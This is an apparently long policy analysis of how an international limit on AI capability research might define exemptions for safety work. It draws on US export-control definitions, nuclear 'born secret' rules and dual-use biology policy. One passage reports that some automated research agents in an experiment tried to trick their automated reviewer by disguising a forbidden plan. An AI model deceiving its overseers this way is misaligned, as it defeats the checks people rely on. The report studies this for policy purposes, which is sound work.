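A compute ceiling would not stop anyone from trying. If each of the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues examined had used one H200 for half an hour at a peak of 990 trillion operations per second, the total would be about 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a third of what the November agreement by Scher and colleagues allows in a single unreported run. An authority that exempted automated safety research would therefore need to control which benchmarks the agents could optimise.

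### Whether the two can be separated

People who think safety and capability research are inseparable often argue from the definition of alignment. If alignment means giving people answers they prefer, it includes giving them better answers, since people generally prefer an intelligent assistant. MT-Bench's high correlation with general capability fits this view. So does the history of GPT-3, which became both safer and easier to sell through the same training on human feedback.

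*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) starts instead from the difference between mainstream AI research and alignment research. Mainstream research demonstrates what a system can do and mostly tries to improve average performance, while alignment research must show what nobody can make the system do and limit the worst outcomes. For example, an auditor who finds that one prompt in a thousand makes a model help with a weapon has learned something important about safety without making the model more capable.

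Much safety research does not itself make models more capable. *Against racing to AGI* says that a large part of it consists of evaluating risks, and many interpretability studies only describe existing models. This work can still help developers raise capability. For example, an evaluation of dangerous hacking skills needs realistic tasks and a program that scores attempts at them, which a developer could also use as a reinforcement learning environment. But the model would become more capable only through further training, which a treaty could restrict.

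The evidence therefore suggests that safety research can be partly separated from capability research. Work that only measures or describes existing models seems to have little direct effect on capability, while work that trains models to behave better often affects both safety and capability. Unfortunately, the second group includes much of the research that might make advanced AI safe to build.

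### Four ways to write an exemption

The November agreement has an exemption for applied research but none for safety research. A safety project is still legal if it does not materially advance towards superintelligence, but it is unclear whether InstructGPT would meet that condition. The lack of a safety exemption is awkward because the drafters suggest that governments might lift the restrictions only after alignment researchers have had years of success.

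A drafter could exempt research by its stated purpose, by the ratio of its safety gain to its capability gain, by a list of approved activities, or by review before the work begins. We can compare these rules by asking how each would have applied when OpenAI was developing InstructGPT.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines AI safety by purpose, counting a project if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing or using AI systems. A rule could borrow this definition, though it is meant to mark out a field of study, not to decide what is legal. InstructGPT would qualify because OpenAI wanted models that were more truthful and less toxic. The student's optimizer might also qualify, because halving the electricity used in training reduces a harm of AI development. Almost any efficiency research could qualify in the same way, and an inspector would find it hard to prove that the researchers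 did not aim to save electricity.

A ratio test would compare a method's results on safety and capability tests, whatever the researchers' motives. It might require the method to close at least twice as large a share of the gap on safety tests as on capability tests. InstructGPT's ratio would then depend on whether the authority counted instruction-following as safety or capability. OpenAI treated it as alignment in 2022, but Chen and colleagues used it as one of their three capability tests in 2026. InstructGPT would probably fail if instruction-following counted as capability, and would have a better chance of passing if it counted as safety.

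A ratio also doesn't limit the size of the capability gain. A method that closed 10 per cent of the safety gap and 5 per cent of the capability gap would pass, but so would one that closed 80 and 40 per cent, with eight times the capability gain. The authority would need a separate limit on the capability gain, as well as a reliable measure of the safety gain. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that alignment research done by AI could look convincing and still contain serious errors that nobody notices. The treaty would then permit a capability gain on the basis of a safety gain that didn't exist.

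With a list of approved kinds of research, researchers would know in advance whether their work qualified. The list could include audits, dangerous-capability evaluations and interpretability studies that do not train a new model. InstructGPT would not qualify. If the drafters added "learning from human preferences", which safety researchers already regarded as alignment work, InstructGPT would qualify, but so would every later attempt to use human preferences to build a better product. The narrow list seems much safer, though some useful safety training would need another route to approval.

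Prior review could provide that route. OpenAI would have submitted its plan, and the authority could have approved the experiment on condition that the team publish its findings about truthfulness but withhold the full training method. The application might include something like the short dual-use assessment that *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) proposes for alignment papers. That assessment is about whether research could help malicious users, so the application would also need a question about capability.

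The reviewers would have the usual difficulty predicting results, and some applicants would mislead them. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, eight of the 1,601 methods involved attempts to trick the automated reviewer, for instance by disguising a forbidden plan. The reviewer ranked none of those eight in its top three. It read the code as well as the description, which a treaty body could also do for large projects.

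Restricting publication would keep the method from other developers, but the company that invented it could still use it. OpenAI, for example, made InstructGPT the default model for its paying customers. To prevent this under a treaty, the authority would have to forbid the company to use the method in its products, which would also keep out any safety improvement the method brought.

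## Export-control definitions and the fundamental research exclusion

American export controls work much like a limit on publication, because they restrict who may receive a method but leave the inventor free to use it. Officials have refined the definitions of controlled knowledge over decades, and someone drafting a limit on research could borrow some of them.

### "Technology" and "required"

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods and software that may need a licence to leave the country. Entries often describe items by their performance, such as the speed of a chip. The rules also cover "technology", meaning information necessary for an item's development, production or use, or for related work such as repair. This information can be in a blueprint, a formula or a conversation. "Development" covers all stages before serial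 production, including design research. Explaining a controlled process to a foreign colleague in California counts as an export to that colleague's country, even if the information never leaves the United States.

The rules control only technology that is "required", meaning the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". They use this narrower test because the word "necessary", read alone, would cover a great deal of the ordinary physics that every chip designer needs. BIS gives the example of a product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Production methods A, B and C together get a manufacturer to 399 MHz. Adding D and E gets the product past 400 MHz, so only D and E are required, even though the manufacturer uses all five.

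### One optimizer in a spam filter and a frontier model

No entry on the list in December 2026 appears to set a performance level for language models. Suppose an entry covered any model that scored at least 80 per cent on an agreed test, and a treaty capped training at 10^24 FLOP. With known methods, a developer would need 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to reach 80 per cent. The student's optimizer halves that to 7.5 × 10^23, below the cap. Her optimizer would then be like D and E, while the familiar network design and data filters around it would be like A, B and C.

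A software company might use the same optimizer to train a spam filter. The filter would not be a controlled item, and the company could sell it abroad. But BIS notes that required technology "may be shared by different products", so the optimizer would remain controlled. The company could still need a licence to explain to a foreign engineer how it trained the filter.

Without the cap, the answer could be different, because a developer could reach 80 per cent with AdamW by using 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the other optimizer would only make the model cheaper. BIS's example does not mention cost, so a lawyer could argue that a method that only saves compute is never "required". Under a cap, though, saving compute may be the only way to reach a higher level. Anyone who used "required" in a research limit would need to state that the test assumes the developer obeys the cap.

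The definition works better for small gains than the November agreement's "dramatically" does. Either of two methods with gains of 1.25 would alone leave the developer needing 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still too much. Together, if their effects don't overlap, they would reduce this to 9.6 × 10^23. BIS counts D and E as a pair whether or not either would have been enough alone, so both methods would probably be required, though the first inventor could not have known this beforehand.

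The Export Administration Regulations don't define "peculiarly responsible". The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a definition in its 2015 *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, but left it out of the final rule in 2016. The most helpful guidance is an example from the definition of "specially designed", a related term that the rules apply to goods and software. One entry covers devices specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. Someone could use a garage door opener for this, but it doesn't qualify because its range is short and its signal is simple. A device with a longer range and signals specific to blasting caps does qualify, because its link to the controlled function is "direct and proximate".

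An optimizer that worked only in small models, such as spam filters, would resemble the garage door opener. The student's optimizer is harder to place because it works in the largest models but isn't specific to them. Her lawyer would cite the garage door opener and an official would cite the 400 MHz example, and both would have a reasonable case. Many of the most valuable methods in machine learning are general in this way, so the dispute would come up constantly.

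Software can escape the "specially designed" definition if its developer had no particular product in mind, but documents from the time of development, such as contracts, marketing plans or patent applications, have to prove it. For a research limit, this would be a stronger test of purpose than a statement written for an inspector, because a company can't easily invent a consistent set of old contracts. It would be hard on the student, who may have only a notebook as evidence.

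Under the definition, cost reductions in an existing product also remain part of "production", while new versions that change its basic performance count as "development". This distinction works for aircraft parts but would not work for training methods under a compute cap, because a developer can turn any reduction in the compute required into higher performance.

### Published information and fundamental research

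Exclusions take most academic work outside these rules, even if it concerns a listed item. One covers published information, which includes anything the public can get and pass on without restriction, such as material from a library, a website or an open conference. An algorithm sent to a journal with the intention of publishing it also qualifies, so foreign reviewers can read it before it appears. Another exclusion covers ordinary university teaching, whereas the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* would stop governments from supporting the teaching of banned research.

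The fundamental research exclusion protects work that is not yet public. It goes back to National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in September 1985, when officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting useful results from American universities. The directive described fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community", as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. Its policy was to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to classify them if national security required control.

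The current export rules use nearly the same definition, but they include mathematics as well as science and engineering. They also require that the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A student who intends to publish and is free to do so can discuss unfinished results with a foreign colleague. A company's researchers can qualify on the same terms.

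Suppose a chip company lends a researcher its hardware on condition that it may veto her paper. She is no longer free to publish, so her results lose the exclusion, even if the company never uses its veto. They regain it if the company later gives up the veto. Her results would have kept the exclusion if the company could only check the draft for its own secrets or for patentable ideas, and the check caused no more than a temporary delay. Even without the exclusion, she may not need a licence. That depends on what the technology is, where it is going and who will use it.

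These conditions could conflict with the safeguards of a research limit. If the InstructGPT team had won approval by agreeing to withhold its full training method, the method would have lost the exclusion because the team had accepted a restriction on publication. If an entry covered the method, the team might then have needed an export licence to discuss it with its own foreign members.

### Why the exclusions point the wrong way

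All 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue come from published papers. The export rules would not control the information in those papers, however much compute the innovations saved. But a change that saved 5 per cent of compute and that a frontier developer kept secret could need a licence, if an entry in the control list covered it and it helped a model to reach the controlled level.

Excluding published research from export controls makes sense when the aim is to keep a foreign rival from getting something it lacks. Once the research is published, the rival has it, and a licence requirement would only burden Americans. A research limit has nearly the opposite priority, because a published method helps everyone training under the cap, while a secret one helps a single developer that inspectors may already be watching. Publication is therefore what a research limit most needs to prevent,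 yet a company could escape the export rules by publishing its method.

Export controls also don't restrict domestic research. A laboratory with an entirely American staff could develop a controlled training method and use it in every model without a licence. Anyone drafting a research limit could borrow the term "required" to describe the methods they want to restrict, but they would have to replace the exclusions and choose a trigger other than export.

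The mismatch is smaller for frontier work than for the field as a whole, because an export-style definition would cover the methods that leading developers keep secret. It would still only slow the spread of those methods to foreigners.

### A control on model weights, and what replaced it

In January 2025, BIS wrote entry 4E091 for AI models, which covered model weights but not methods. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* gives the threshold as 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and notes that the entry did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or other code. BIS believed that no existing model had reached the threshold.

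The entry exempted published weights and any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published model. If a company had published a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, every closed model below that figure would have been exempt, and publishing a model trained with even more operations would have raised the threshold again. A developer who started from published weights could add up to 10^25 operations of its own training, and sometimes more, without the resulting model being controlled.

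BIS measured a model's power only by the number of operations used to train it, so the entry had the same gap as a compute cap. A developer using the student's optimizer could have trained a model that normally took 1.4 × 10^26 operations while staying under the threshold, then exported it without a licence.

The government never enforced the entry. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule containing 4E091 and planned to rescind it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new rule, effective on 19 November 2026, removed the entry and instead regulates remote access to chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more computing capacity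 than about 760 H100s supply.

This rule has a purpose-based exemption for computing provided solely for "commercial recommender systems", which must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. The spam filter might qualify, since it filters content by its attributes. A project to develop a better optimizer on the same chips probably would not, because the optimizer could also be used to train other models. "Exclusively" is therefore a much stricter test for dual use than "required", but it describes a finished system, and few research methods have only one possible use.

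The Treasury Department's rules on American investment in China, which took effect in January 2025, also rely on training compute. They prohibit investments in Chinese companies developing models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological sequences. Investors must notify the Treasury if the model is trained with more than 10^23 operations. Lower or no compute thresholds apply to some military and surveillance uses. A Chinese company that only studied optimizers on small models would probably fall below all of these thresholds. Congress ordered the Treasury to write new rules in December 2025, so the thresholds may change.

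A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 comes closer to restricting research itself. The bill, which has apparently not become law, would stop American companies from conducting AI research in China or with Chinese companies. This actor-based definition depends on the researcher's partner, so it could cover a joint project on reading X-rays but not a major advance in training efficiency made entirely within the United States.

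### The letters to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models without adding an entry to its control list. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a 12 June order to cut off access to the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including employees of Anthropic who are foreign nationals. The company disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

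According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the order was an "is informed" letter, meaning that BIS told one company that it needed a licence for particular transactions. Mayer Brown (2026) traces the order's legal basis to a law on emerging and foundational technologies and to a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm considers it novel to treat an AI model as an item under the export rules and to treat access to a model as an export.

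That second step is hard to fit within the definitions. A user who asks a model for a poem doesn't receive its weights or any information needed to build it, so it is hard to say which controlled item has left the country. A reply to a request for a faster optimizer might well be "technology", but the letter applied to both requests. The essay treats it as unsettled whether a reply to a foreign user is an export.

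The restriction did not last long. A letter of 26 June let listed organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A letter of 30 June ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* says that Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions after that. If so, the limit must have had some basis other than the licence requirement in the June letters.

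A letter that names two products is a clear definition for the company that receives it, but other developers learn very little from it. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but it argued that other companies' models could do the same things. A competitor could not have worked out which property of a model would prompt the next letter. According to the National Law Review, nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. The head of BIS told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Like the emergency power in the draft treaties, such letters would let a research authority act quickly, but researchers could not plan for them.

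### Restricted Data

The "born secret" rule comes from the Atomic Energy Act, which controls a whole subject first and releases parts of it later. The Act defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition sets no performance threshold and excludes only data that the government has removed from the category.

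The Atomic Energy Act requires officials to decide from time to time which Restricted Data people can publish without undue risk. They have released a great deal this way, including much of the science behind civil power reactors. A weapon secret that appears in a newspaper remains Restricted Data until officials decide otherwise, whereas export controls stop applying to a process as soon as its owner lawfully publishes it.

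Under export controls, an unlisted item usually needs no licence, so an important training method that officials overlook can spread freely. Under the nuclear default, a fact about weapons stays secret even if officials overlook it. The nuclear default is therefore safer for a research limit if the main concern is missing one important method.

Suppose a treaty defined restricted data as everything concerning methods for training general-purpose AI. The student's optimizer would be controlled as soon as she wrote it down for that purpose, before she had measured any gain. The definition would also cover existing textbooks. When Congress passed the first version of the nuclear law in 1946, the government controlled most of the knowledge it wanted to protect. By contrast, anyone can already download the main methods for training a language model. The authority would have to start by releasing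 from control everything published before the treaty, and that work would then function much like the November agreement's whitelist.

After that, officials would have to decide on each new finding. If each paper took one official two days to review, 10,000 papers a year would require about 90 officials. A government could easily afford that many, but they would probably be no better than conference reviewers at telling which methods matter.

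## Experiment categories in dual-use biology

American policy on dangerous biology has required far fewer decisions from officials than the nuclear default would. For most of its history, it has covered a project only if the work involved a listed organism and was likely to change that organism in a listed way. Testing an existing antibiotic on plague bacteria needed no special review, but trying to make plague bacteria resist antibiotics did. The second kind of project can be dual-use research of concern, meaning research that has a legitimate purpose but produces results somebody could misuse.

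The same combination might suit AI. A rule based on a list of topics such as "optimizers" restricts too much research, and one based on measured gains applies too late. A rule that required both a listed kind of model and an expected effect could restrict less than the topic list and apply before any gain is measured.

### From the Fink report to a list of agents

The listed effects go back to a 2004 report by the US National Research Council, usually called the Fink report after its chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink. It recommended that specialists review seven kinds of experiment before anyone carried them out or published the details. They would show how to make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resist useful drugs, increase its virulence (how severe a disease it causes), help it spread, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or turn it into a weapon. The report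 did not limit these categories to particular microbes.

The United States Government (2012) added that limit in a policy covering 15 agents and toxins, including Ebola virus, plague bacteria and highly pathogenic avian influenza. The policy also combined drug resistance and escaping detection into one category, replaced the weapons category with one for making an agent more stable or easier to disseminate, and added categories for making a population more susceptible and recreating an extinct agent. Agencies had to review any project that "produces, aims to produce, or is reasonably anticipated to produce" a listed effect in a listed agent, then decide whether somebody could directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat.

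The United States Government (2024) wrote a much broader replacement. Its first category covered dozens of agents and nine effects. Its second covered any pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause at least moderate disease, whether or not it was on a list. COGR, an association of research universities, objected that this vastly expanded the range of research that needed review and imposed substantial new burdens.

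The 2024 policy also defined "reasonably anticipated". An outcome meets the definition if specialists in the field would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely". The outcome does not have to be the most probable one, so an influenza experiment that would probably weaken the virus still needs review if experts see a real chance that it will help the virus spread.

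That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump issued an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the order's definitions superseded the agency's own work on the 2024 policy. (NIH, the National Institutes of Health, is the main federal funder of medical research.)

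The order targeted "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain of function is a general term for giving an organism a new or stronger property, which biologists do routinely. The order's definition, as the University of Maine reproduces it, covered research on a disease-causing agent "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility", but only if the work could have significant consequences for society and sought or achieved one of seven outcomes, close to those of 2012. The order dropped the test of whether an outcome could reasonably be expected. Taken literally, the definition therefore excluded a project that was likely, but not intended, to make a virus spread more easily, until the project did so.

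### The policy in force in December 2026

The White House missed its deadline for a replacement policy (Reason, 2025) and issued it on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late (United States Government, 2026). The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and requires an independent federal panel to review borderline projects.

| Policy | Organisms covered | Effects | How likely the effect must be |
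|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 listed agents and toxins | 7 | "Reasonably anticipated", without a definition |
| 2024, first category | A much longer list | 9 | "Reasonably anticipated", meaning a non-trivial likelihood |
| 2024, second category | Any pathogen that could cause a pandemic | 4 | The same |
| 2025 order | Any disease-causing agent or toxin | 7 | Sought or achieved |
| 2026, banned | Any harmful biological agent | 7 | Sought, achieved or a "substantial risk" |
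| 2026, reviewed | Any harmful biological agent | The same 7 | "Could potentially result" |

The new policy has replaced the earlier ones, but agencies have not finished implementing it. They had 120 days, until 17 November, to publish guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps projects already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until the agency has its own requirements. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* still had the policy on its watchlist and mentioned no such requirements. A researcher with a borderline project therefore appears to be subject to both the July definitions and the suspension that began with the 2025 order.

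Dropping the list of agents makes the consequences test much more important. The 2026 policy counts any microorganism that can harm a living organism as a biological agent. Read literally, this includes a virus that infects only bacteria, and changing which bacteria it infects would be a listed effect. Such an experiment falls outside the policy only because it is unlikely to have "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals. Someone has to make that judgement for every such experiment, whereas the 2012 policy would have excluded this one because the virus was not on its list.

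The policy also defines its terms for likelihood unevenly. It defines "has the potential" the way its predecessor defined "reasonably anticipated", but it does not define "substantial risk", the phrase that separates a banned project from one that only needs review.

### Mousepox, bird flu and the Wuhan grant

In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse plagues by making mice infertile reported that they had added the gene for interleukin-4, a signalling protein of the immune system, to mousepox virus. They hoped this would strengthen the animals' immune response to their own eggs. Instead, the virus killed mice from a strain that normally resists mousepox, as well as many vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and the result suggested a way to defeat the smallpox vaccine.

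The mousepox researchers said they had not expected their result. Two other virologists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued the same year that earlier research had made it predictable. Since the mousepox team were specialists too, a test based on what specialists would expect depends on which specialists an official asks.

The 2012 policy would not have covered the mousepox experiment, since mousepox was not on its list. The 2026 policy might, because its definition of harmful consequences includes information hazards, and a result counts once it is achieved, even if nobody sought it. If so, the team would have to stop immediately and notify its funder within 24 hours. A team that failed to recognise what it had found could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, which is much harsher than punishing only people who hide a result.

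The bird flu experiments of 2011 were easier to classify. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each set out to learn whether H5N1 influenza could spread between mammals through the air, and each produced a virus that spread between ferrets. The agent was dangerous, and the researchers were deliberately testing for the effect. In a 2012 talk, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, an NIH official used H5N1 research as a case study alongside the new policy (Patterson, 2012).

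It was debatable whether Kawaoka's virus was still the listed agent, because it combined one H5N1 gene with seven from the 2009 pandemic strain. But most of the dispute was about publication. A federal advisory board first asked both groups to withhold details, then accepted revised papers, and journals published both in 2012. The definition could be used to identify the research, but not to decide what to do about it. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) writes that the July policy would prohibit experiments like these.

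The dispute over research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology was about what counts as gain-of-function research. NIH funded EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, which paid for the research. Researchers at the institute took the spike proteins that newly found bat coronaviruses use to enter cells and attached them to another bat virus called WIV1. Since 2014 the US government had paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. NIH officials decided in 2016 that the pause did not apply, because they did not expect the hybrids to be more dangerous in mammals. They required the researchers to stop and report any hybrid that grew more than ten times as well as its parent virus.

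In one experiment, mice with a human cell receptor became sicker from a hybrid than from WIV1. NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly, and EcoHealth replied that it had. NIH also maintained that the work fell outside the rules that replaced the pause in 2017, because nobody had shown that these bat viruses infected people. Critics such as the molecular biologist Richard Ebright answered that the hybrid had plainly gained a function. In 2024 Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, told Congress that the agency had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan in the generic sense of the term, which the rules did not regulate. (NIH says the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have become it.)

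Both sides could accept the mouse results and still disagree, because one used the everyday meaning of the term and the other used the regulatory one. The tenfold condition was more precise, but people still argued about whether and when the grantee had reported. A treaty that replaced "dramatically" with a gain of 1.5 could lead to similar arguments.

### How many projects the definitions caught

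The 2012 policy required agencies to count first the projects that involved a listed agent and then those that were also likely to have a listed effect. Agencies sent these counts to a White House adviser, and the policy did not require them to publish the figures.

The 2014 pause stopped 21 projects. NIH later let 10 continue, which left 8 on influenza and 3 on MERS. Under the 2017 framework, only three projects are known to have gone through the full departmental review in about five years. The definition may have been appropriately narrow, or funders may have rarely referred projects for review, and the totals alone aren't enough to tell which. An AI authority would need to publish how many projects it examined and cleared, as well as how many it restricted.

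The 2026 policy adds a check on researchers who wrongly report that their project falls outside the definition. Applicants must state in writing whether their project meets it, and the federal panel may audit up to 25 per cent of the negative answers each year. The same rule applied to 10,000 machine learning projects a year would mean at most 2,500 audits, which about 23 officials could complete at two days each.

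### A listed model, a listed effect and an expectation

An AI version of the 2012 rule could require review when a project

1. uses a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^22 FLOP,
2. would cut the compute needed to train such a model by at least a third, or would help developers hide the training from inspectors, and
3. has a non-trivial likelihood of that effect, in the judgement of specialists.

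Cutting the compute required by one third is the same as a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5. The part about hiding matches the biological category of evading detection. The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* already restricts research based on its effects but has no list of models, so it is closer to the 2026 biology policy than to the 2012 one.

The 2017 transformer paper would fail the first condition because its experiments used far too little compute. A drafter could widen the condition to cover any method that somebody might use in a model above 10^22 FLOP. The expectation test would then have required a specialist in 2017 to see only a real chance that an architecture so efficient at translation would also save compute in larger language models, not to foresee chatbots. The paper would probably have gone to review.

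UltraFineWeb, the filtered web dataset from 2025, was clearly built to improve language models. The original form of the first condition might still exclude it, because researchers can compare filters on small models. Under the wider condition, the result depends on whether it cuts compute by a third, and on which dataset it is compared with. The 12-fold gain that Patel and Han measured between 2019 and 2025 averages about 1.51-fold a year, which is a cut of about a third. A typical new dataset would therefore fall almost exactly on the threshold if officials compared it with the previous year's, and far above it if they compared it with OpenWebText.

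The expectation test is also far less selective in AI. Suppose one new optimizer in twenty achieves the required cut in compute in a large run, and nobody can tell beforehand which, so each project has a 5 per cent chance of success. If officials consider 5 per cent trivial, the rule covers none of the projects, although a laboratory that tries twenty optimizers has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. If they consider it non-trivial, the rule covers every project, including the student's. Biology has the same ambiguity, but relatively few biologists are trying to make dangerous viruses spread better, while a large share of machine learning research aims to save compute.

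The 2026 policy has a criterion for separating banned research from controlled research, which the AI treaties lack. A treaty could ban projects with a substantial risk of a large capability gain and only review those with a smaller risk, preferably with a percentage specified for each category.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis proposed in 2023 that governments adapt the dual-use framework to research on large language models. Their concern was misuse, so their proposal is closer to the framework's use in biology than a limit on efficiency research would be. Reviewers can describe the specific harm from a study of how to make a model give better instructions for a weapon, but a better optimizer helps a weapons designer, a hospital and a translation service equally. Importing norms from biology calls for the same caution that Toby Shevlane and Allan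 Dafoe urged in 2020 about importing disclosure norms from computer security, because the balance between helping attackers and helping defenders may differ in AI.

A list of biological agents works because a laboratory has to possess the organism, and an inspector can ask to see the freezer where it keeps plague bacteria. The AI counterpart is a method, which researchers can develop on a small model and apply to a large one without transferring any material. Inspectors could use a list of models above a threshold to identify where a method would be dangerous, but not where researchers will invent it.

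Oversight of biology also relies on institutions in a way that oversight of AI could not. The American policies work mainly through federal grants. The 2026 policy requires universities with relevant projects to set up a review committee of at least five experts, but only encourages institutions without federal life-science funding to do the same. Such a funding condition would have little effect on OpenAI or Anthropic, whose research money is mostly private. It might apply to the student through her university, but not if she rented the eight chips with her own money.

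The 2026 policy mostly excludes purely computational work, even software that designs new biological agents, unless a listed foreign entity is involved. Its restrictions apply when a proposal includes plans to create or modify the agent in a laboratory. For an optimizer, the closest equivalent to that laboratory step is the large training run in which a developer first uses it, and the November agreement's whitelist would already apply to that run.
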